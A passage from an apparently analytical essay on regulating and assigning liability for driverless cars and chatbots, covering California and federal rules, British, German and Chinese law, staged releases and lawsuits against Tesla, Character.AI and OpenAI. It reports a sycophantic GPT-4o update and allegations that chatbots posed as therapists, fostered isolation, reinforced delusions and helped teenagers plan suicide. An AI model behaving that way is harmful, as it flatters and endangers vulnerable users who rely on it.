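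Together these came to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Losing its permits hurt the company far more. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, replaced its leaders and, as Fortune (2024) reported, laid off about a quarter of its staff. It returned to a few cities with supervised cars, but in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The suspension probably wasn't the only reason for that decision.

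### California's rules since 2026

California's DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

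For ordinary cars, a 50,000-mile test can reveal only a very bad system. Waymo's fleet drives that far in roughly two hours. The second phase is the better test because a human catches some of the mistakes in the first. By Waymo's benchmark, a car twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and one ten times as dangerous would have about a 15 per cent chance.

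The DMV therefore has to rely more on the *safety case*, the company's documented argument, with evidence in at least 14 areas, that its vehicles and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV will assess the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts. Before granting a commercial permit, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the rules don't define. The company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, such as a new level of automation or new days of operation. If it runs robotaxis, it must separately satisfy the CPUC.

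Several of the rules respond to cars that blocked emergency crews or broke traffic laws. The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can send an electronic order that marks off an area, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out. The car that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March delayed it by perhaps two minutes, so such an order might not have helped that crew, but it should help more at a fire that lasts for hours.

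Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a moving violation, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The notice is more a record for the DMV than a fine. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is "what happens". The DMV now has milder options than suspension. It can limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, so a fault around school buses could lead to an order to avoid certain streets at certain hours. A regulator that can only suspend a whole service may wait too long to act on a fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

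### The federal approach and the Zoox exemption

The federal government does not license driverless cars. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. NHTSA checks afterwards and deals with faults through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. The reporter David Shepardson notes that a fully self-driving car needs no NHTSA approval if it has the controls a human driver would use.

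Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a car with no steering wheel or pedals and with seats that face one another. The company first certified that the car met the standards. NHTSA opened an audit in March 2023, inspected two cars and in December 2024 reported multiple apparent violations, according to its document closing the audit. Zoox then applied for exemptions. From August 2025 it could give demonstration rides, but NHTSA's terms barred it from charging fares.

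In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to run a commercial service. Its notice (NHTSA, 2026) exempts Zoox's car from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028. The agency allows Zoox, which had 105 vehicles, up to 2,500 in each of the two years. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the driving system matures. Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its cars operate and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. ARY News' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that paid rides were due to begin in Las Vegas on 10 August. Elsewhere Zoox still has to satisfy state and local authorities before it can charge for rides.

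This is staged permission of a sort, but the law bases it on the car's equipment. When considering an exemption, NHTSA can ask whether Zoox's car stops in as short a distance as one with a brake pedal. In the ruling, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency acknowledged that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver, and that it had no authority to require better driving as a condition of an exemption. As a result, if Zoox put the same software in a car with a steering wheel that nobody touched, the federal conditions on where and how it operates would no longer apply, although the danger to pedestrians would be about the same.

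Tesla may avoid those conditions without adding a steering wheel. It hasn't sought an exemption for its two-seat Cybercab, and NHTSA has proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that the ruling made it easier for Tesla to certify the car itself. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety objected that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". Her objection is too sweeping for Waymo, which has a good injury record, but it is fair for companies that don't publish their mileage.

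### Tests of driving competence

NHTSA wants to set the first federal standards for how driverless cars drive. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather the data. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency will start by identifying "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Morrison hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A consortium that began in July 2026 would run until mid-2029, so to meet that goal, either the consortium would have to finish early or NHTSA would have to issue the standards before it finishes.

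Federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective, and Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. This is easy for braking distance, but for driving it pushes the agency towards fixed tests, which engineers can tune software to pass. A person who stops for a school bus in a driving test will probably stop for the next one, but Waymo's cars passed stopped buses for more than one reason, and a test that caught one fault might have missed another. Testers could randomly vary the street, the weather and the children's movements within published ranges, then set a pass mark for all the tests combined. The standard would still be objective, but the company couldn't prepare for the exact scene.

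### Approval before use in Britain, Germany and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government approval before a vehicle can operate as self-driving. The government may give approval only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The principles for judging this must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average human driver used in American crash comparisons. Investigators of a crash like the one in Santa Monica would therefore compare the car with a careful driver.

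The Act makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify safety information. Had Cruise operated in Britain under the Act, it would have risked prosecution under the vehicle law itself. As of late 2026, most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, but ministers brought forward a permit scheme for small taxi-like and bus-like pilots to spring 2026. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, so British cities have a veto that San Francisco lacked.

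Germany has had a law for cars without drivers since 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant German state approves the area where it will run. The vehicle's keeper must provide a *technical supervisor*, a qualified person who can shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it can't continue on its own. The supervisor need not watch all the time, because the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition alone. This avoids asking a bored person to intervene within a second, but a fleet that sends many proposals at once could still produce a backlog like the one in San Francisco's power cut. The law also adopts the ethics commission's ban on weighing possible victims by personal characteristics. Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has allowed trials of remote driving, in which a person steers the vehicle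 from a distance.

China combines national pilots with city permits. In November 2023 four national bodies invited carmakers to apply, jointly with a fleet operator and a city, to put Level 3 and Level 4 models on selected roads. The first two Level 3 approvals came in December 2025, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres per hour and the other for roads in Beijing at up to 80. Beijing let robotaxi companies remove the safety employee in stages. In 2022 it allowed Baidu and Pony.ai to move the employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, and in 2023 to begin tests with nobody in the car. Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles has been in force since April 2025.

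Chinese transport guidelines of December 2023 also require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars and would need 1,000 at that ratio. The rule would have shortened San Francisco's backlog, but it would make a safe system expensive without improving its driving. A regulator could start with one officer for three cars and relax the ratio each time a company passes a drill.

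### What can go wrong with the stages

A regulator that relies on the company's account can widen a permission based on false evidence. The DMV would have known on 3 October 2023 about the dragging if the law had required Cruise to send the full recording automatically after any crash with an injury. California now requires companies to report mileage, system failures, stranded cars and hard braking, which would let officials calculate rates for companies other than Waymo. Even accurate evidence goes out of date with each new software release.

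Companies also have reasons to press for the next stage before the evidence is available. NHTSA's new interim rule lets vehicles built before an exemption qualify for it later. A company therefore doesn't have to scrap its test fleet, but it could also build thousands of cars and then tell the regulator that a refusal would waste them. Congress may also remove some of the numerical limits. In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked it to lift "restrictive deployment caps" and create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, according to Mondaq (2026). He also asked for mandatory safety management systems.

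National rules should cover how well a car must drive, while states and cities should keep the power to close streets and restrict operating hours. A single national standard would save companies from satisfying dozens of states, and a car's ability to recognise a fire hose shouldn't depend on which state it is in. But local officials know where emergencies are happening, and they were the first to report the problems with school buses and ambulances. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin comes close to this division for emergencies. It would extend California's 30-second and two-minute rules to the whole country and let officials keep cars out of an area for up to 72 hours. For now, Hunton (2026) advises companies that they still have to deal with each state's rules.

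Delaying or limiting self-driving cars leads to more injuries if the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace. Waymo's cars average roughly 1,000 miles a week each, so 2,500 Zoox cars used as heavily would drive about 130 million miles a year. If they were as safe as Waymo's and replaced human driving, they would prevent about 400 injury crashes a year by Waymo's figures, and a limit half as high would prevent only 200. If they crashed twice as often as human drivers, there would be about 500 more injury crashes a year. Outsiders can't yet tell which case is closer to the truth. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a limit in the first year, but not to keep it after the mileage and crash reports are in. A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by setting a date for each decision and publishing in advance what evidence would be enough.

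### Whether chatbots could go through the same steps

A chatbot company can release a new version to everyone overnight, and a regulator can't confine it to certain streets as it can a self-driving car. But the company can limit how many people get the new version and withhold its riskier features. The first stage might give 100,000 consenting adults a version that has no memory or romantic characters and limits the length of conversations. Later stages would add more users, then features, and finally teenagers.

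Companies already choose to release some models in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. In 2025 it tested an update to GPT-4o on a small share of its users, who seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off. OpenAI released the update in April and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The trial did not reveal this problem because it measured users' approval, which sycophancy raises.

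The same first stage would work better if clinicians judged the replies. By OpenAI's estimate, 100,000 users would include about 150 people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If clinicians read one conversation from each and found no dangerous reply, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2 per cent. On a service with 800 million weekly users, a 2 per cent rate would still mean dangerous replies to 24,000 of these people a week. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 conversations without a dangerous reply, or about 20 weeks with 100,000 users. That is slow for an industry that replaces its models every few months, but it would allow time for delusions and dependence to appear, which a one-week trial wouldn't.

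The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested in *Safe before sale* (2023) that governments oversee large AI models somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, requiring developers to satisfy a regulator at certain points before going further. China's draft rules of December 2025 on human-like chatbots would have required a company to file a safety assessment when it launched a service, changed it significantly, or reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The monthly threshold is close to the size of trial that could detect a fairly common fault. But an assessment that the company writes itself is much weaker than a permit, as Cruise's reports showed.

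Withdrawing a chatbot is harder than withdrawing a robotaxi, because passengers can call a taxi instead, while Doubao's users mourned the characters they lost. A regulator should therefore order a company to return to its previous version, and shut the service down only if that version is dangerous too. This means requiring companies to keep the previous version ready. Neither order would work on a model that anyone can download and run, so the trial of such a model would have to finish before its developer publishes it.

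## Who answers when an unsupervised system does harm

A regulator can take a robotaxi off the road or order a chatbot company to restore its previous version, but that doesn't compensate people already hurt. Victims and their families usually have to ask a court to decide who was responsible. Courts are used to asking what a driver or a doctor did wrong, but that question has no obvious answer when software drove the car or wrote the reply.

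### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines able to learn would cause some harm for which nobody is to blame. With its unstated step filled in, his reasoning goes like this:

- A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
- A learning system forms its own rules from data and experience, so neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
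- The system can't deserve blame either, because it isn't a moral agent.
- Therefore nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning systems cause.

The claim that nobody has enough control is the argument's weak point. A drunk driver doesn't choose or foresee which pedestrian he will hit, but he chose to drive and knew it was dangerous, so people rightly blame him. A company likewise can't predict each reply its chatbot will give, but it decides when to release the model, to whom and after what tests. Before OpenAI released an update that made its model sycophantic in April 2025, some of its testers had noticed something wrong with the model's manner.

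A gap in responsibility remains for failures that careful testing wouldn't have revealed. The first time a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after the August 2025 update may be an example. By the time Austin's schools had documented 19 cases, Waymo could foresee another.

The law can make someone pay for harm even when nobody is to blame. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence even if they did nothing wrong themselves, and in Germany a car's keeper is liable for injuries the car causes, regardless of who was at fault. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes, and is often best placed to reduce that harm. Courts and legislatures can apply the same principle to the designers, operators and owners of a learning system.

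This reply closes the gap in compensation but only part of the gap in blame. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), pointed out that seriously injured people often want a wrongdoer punished, and a payment from a blameless company doesn't satisfy that wish. They may then blame somebody who doesn't deserve it.

### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology and its maker.

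One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they seldom flew by hand at that altitude. Many people blamed the pilots, who had made serious mistakes, and paid less attention to the automation that had left them out of practice. After the Tempe crash, the test car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber.

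Elish's idea is a reason to compare each party's share of the blame with its share of the control. The nearest person can still have done something wrong, as the operator in Tempe did by watching a television show. For a chatbot, the nearest person is the user, who may also be the victim.

### Who is responsible for a car

With a Level 2 feature, the person in the driver's seat is legally the driver and answers for bad driving, though the manufacturer may share the cost if a defect contributed. A robotaxi has no driver to charge, so Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences.

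A person injured by a robotaxi can sue the company, but proving a defect in the car's software may require expensive experts. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman proposed a simpler test, under which the manufacturer would be liable whenever a human driver would be liable for negligence for driving the same way. The victim would then need to show only that the car ran a red light, for example, without having to explain why it did.

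Level 3 is the hardest case because responsibility can shift between the driver and the company during a trip. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this by defining a *user-in-charge*, a person in a position to drive who isn't driving. While an authorised system is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible instead, and the government can fine it, order it to make changes or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car.

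| Who is driving in Britain | Who answers for bad driving | Who pays an injured person first |
|---|---|---|
| A person using driver assistance | The driver | The driver's insurer, if the driver was at fault |
| An authorised system, with a user-in-charge | The authorised company | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |
| An authorised system, with nobody in charge | The authorised company, with a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the trip | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |

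Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to bring a claim against a software company. The rule has exceptions, for example when the car's owner failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

A user-in-charge can still become a moral crumple zone. If the system alerts her to take over and she doesn't respond in time, she loses her immunity. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took 25.7 seconds to take control, so a warning period of ten seconds could make slow but ordinary people criminally responsible.

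### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These facts and the main figures below come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

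In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the victims, responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million in compensation, its share of a total loss of about $129 million.

On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness, not a defect, and has said that his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's control of its speed. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's claims had misled McGee about the car's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

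These positions are closer than they sound. A driver can be reckless partly because a manufacturer encouraged him to rely on a system that needed constant supervision, and a jury can divide responsibility between them. A manufacturers' trade association objects that this punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). But inattention is a well-known effect of automation, so the maker of a Level 2 feature can foresee it and design against it.

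The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would leave about $129 million in punitive damages and $172 million overall. If it counted the victims' whole loss, the limit would be about $387 million, and the punitive award would already be within it.

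If the verdict stands, it will show that a company can't always avoid liability by making its customer responsible for supervision. It won't decide who is liable when a robotaxi crashes, because in this case a human driver was supposed to be supervising.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into sexual role-play, posed as a real person and a psychotherapist, and left him unwilling to live outside the world they created. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She also sued the founders and Google, which she said had contributed to the technology.

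In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot had harmed Sewell. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided whether it had.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had software that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. If true, this would be useful evidence that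 a safer design was available.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* contains claims of strict product liability and negligence over both the chatbot's design and its lack of warnings. The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. The family is therefore trying to hold liable not only the company but also people who made decisions or profited.

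OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that he had misused the product by breaching its terms. That defence places responsibility on a 16-year-old in distress, and it is weak if OpenAI could foresee that such users would ignore the terms.

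In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate Raine with 11 other cases, and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight that the lawyers described in their motion. Five of these were for wrongful death, involving people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

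More families have since sued OpenAI, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Eight states against OpenAI

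On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may answer much the same questions differently.

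The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged or assisted suicide and violence. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. They argue mainly that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading the public.

That theory avoids the most difficult problem in the families' cases, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state can generally win penalties for a misleading safety claim by proving what OpenAI told people and that this was likely to mislead them.

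The states also claim that OpenAI created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as public health. States have used this theory against opioid makers with mixed success. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it held that the theory didn't cover selling a lawful product.

Besides penalties and damages, the states want orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A court could judge whether a chatbot's safety claims were false, but it would struggle to certify that a future model shares human values, because researchers don't know how to verify that.

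Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that "no system is perfect" and said the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). The states' allegations remain unproven, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described them as allegations on 4 December.

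### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The rule applies to products but not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California cases. In October 2026, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

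OpenAI can draw on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable, because product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them like a compass. A chatbot resembles both, since it conveys ideas but also does a job for its user.

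Lawyers disagree about what the judge in Garcia decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that she left the question open. The first account is closer to her order, which treated the app as a product for claims about design defects but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Her ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind California courts.

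That distinction works for missing age checks or parental controls. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, which results from design but appears only in what the chatbot writes. A court could ask whether the company could have reduced the behaviour by changing the training or the filters, without deciding which opinions the chatbot should express.

National Law Review calls OpenAI's argument potentially decisive, but it would defeat only the strict liability claims. The Raines could still try to prove negligence by showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 settles the question there by counting software as a product. It also counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

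### Whether its replies are protected speech

In Garcia, the company argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what a chatbot writes. The judge let the company rely on its users' rights but wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The company's argument has some support in earlier cases about art. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's suicide, partly because the First Amendment protected the songs. If courts let families sue over every sad song or novel, musicians and writers would avoid the subject of suicide.

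But a song is the same for every listener, and its writer doesn't know that one of them is in danger, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for a particular person, who may have just disclosed a plan to die. Someone who knowingly encourages that person can sometimes be held legally responsible, even if he used only words. It would be odd for a company to have more protection because no human chose the words. The speech defence is stronger when a chatbot only supplies facts that anyone could find in a library, which is part of what OpenAI argues in the Florida State University suits.

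Another defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. TNW (2026) reported that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, while National Law Review listed the issue as unsettled. The defence fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the replies.

### Whether the chatbot caused the death

A family suing a company over a suicide normally has to show that the death probably wouldn't have happened without the company's wrongful conduct. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act rather than the legal result of someone else's influence, although they make exceptions.

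OpenAI's evidence about Adam Raine could support more than one conclusion. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. But they also made him more vulnerable to a harmful reply, and OpenAI could expect to have users like him. The 100 messages urging him to seek help count in OpenAI's favour only if the other messages didn't undo their effect. OpenAI and the Raines both rely on the conversation, and a court would need to read all of it in order.

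In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit against OpenAI alongside a separate suit over his mother's death. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

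Statistics can't establish that a chatbot caused a particular death when the effect is small. If a chatbot raised suicides among its users from 1,500 to 1,575 a week, as in the earlier invented example, the chance that it caused any particular suicide would be only about 5 per cent, so every family would lose its case without further evidence from the transcripts.

Emotional harm without physical injury may be even harder to bring to court. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that DraftKings, a gambling company, had addicted its users, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Under that rule, a man who spent a year dependent on a companion chatbot might have no product claim. But TNW reports that in March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction in minors and awarded $381 million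 in total.

### How well lawsuits encourage caution

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful but lets it decide how to design its product. Suppose a safeguard would cost $30 million a year and prevent ten deaths, and a court would award $10 million for each death. A company that expected to pay for all ten would install the safeguard to avoid paying $100 million, even if no regulator knew the safeguard existed.

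Liability works only if victims usually win. If eight of the ten families could prove their case, the company would still save $80 million. But if psychological causation were so hard to prove that only one family could do it, the company would save $10 million and might decide not to spend the $30 million. A robotaxi crash leaves sensor recordings and a wrecked car as evidence, so liability is likely to encourage caution more for cars than for chatbots.

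Punitive damages can make up for the cases in which a company doesn't pay for harm it caused. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that if a company pays for only one in ten of the injuries it causes, it should pay ten times the loss in that case. Tesla's total bill in Benavides is 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which by this reasoning would be right if Tesla paid in about one in six of the cases where it should. Nobody knows how often it does pay, and Florida awards punitive damages for serious misconduct, not to make up for cases where the company didn't pay.

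Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to invent safer products (Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both groups have money at stake, and both effects are possible. A company that must pay for the harm it causes but gets nothing for the crashes it prevents could delay a car that would save lives. That risk is a reason to keep awards close to the harm done, but it doesn't justify excusing the company from paying.

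Liability is also slow. More than seven years after the crash in Florida, Tesla was still appealing. Garcia's settlement compensated a family, but it left other companies without a ruling they could have learned from on whether the chatbot caused the death. Lawsuits can still have an effect before a verdict. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and Character.AI closed open-ended chats to minors while Garcia's case was pending, although both companies were also under pressure from the press and legislators.

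The threat of a lawsuit sometimes encourages the wrong kind of caution. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI, sued over a mass shooting in Canada, argues that it shouldn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. A therapist knows her patient, but OpenAI's software flags many harmless people, and a duty to report everyone it flags would send the police to them. The company's position is much closer to a therapist's once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and judged the threat real. But if liability began only at that point, a company could avoid it by employing no reviewers. Courts could prevent this by also asking whether a reasonable company of that size would have had someone review the conversation.
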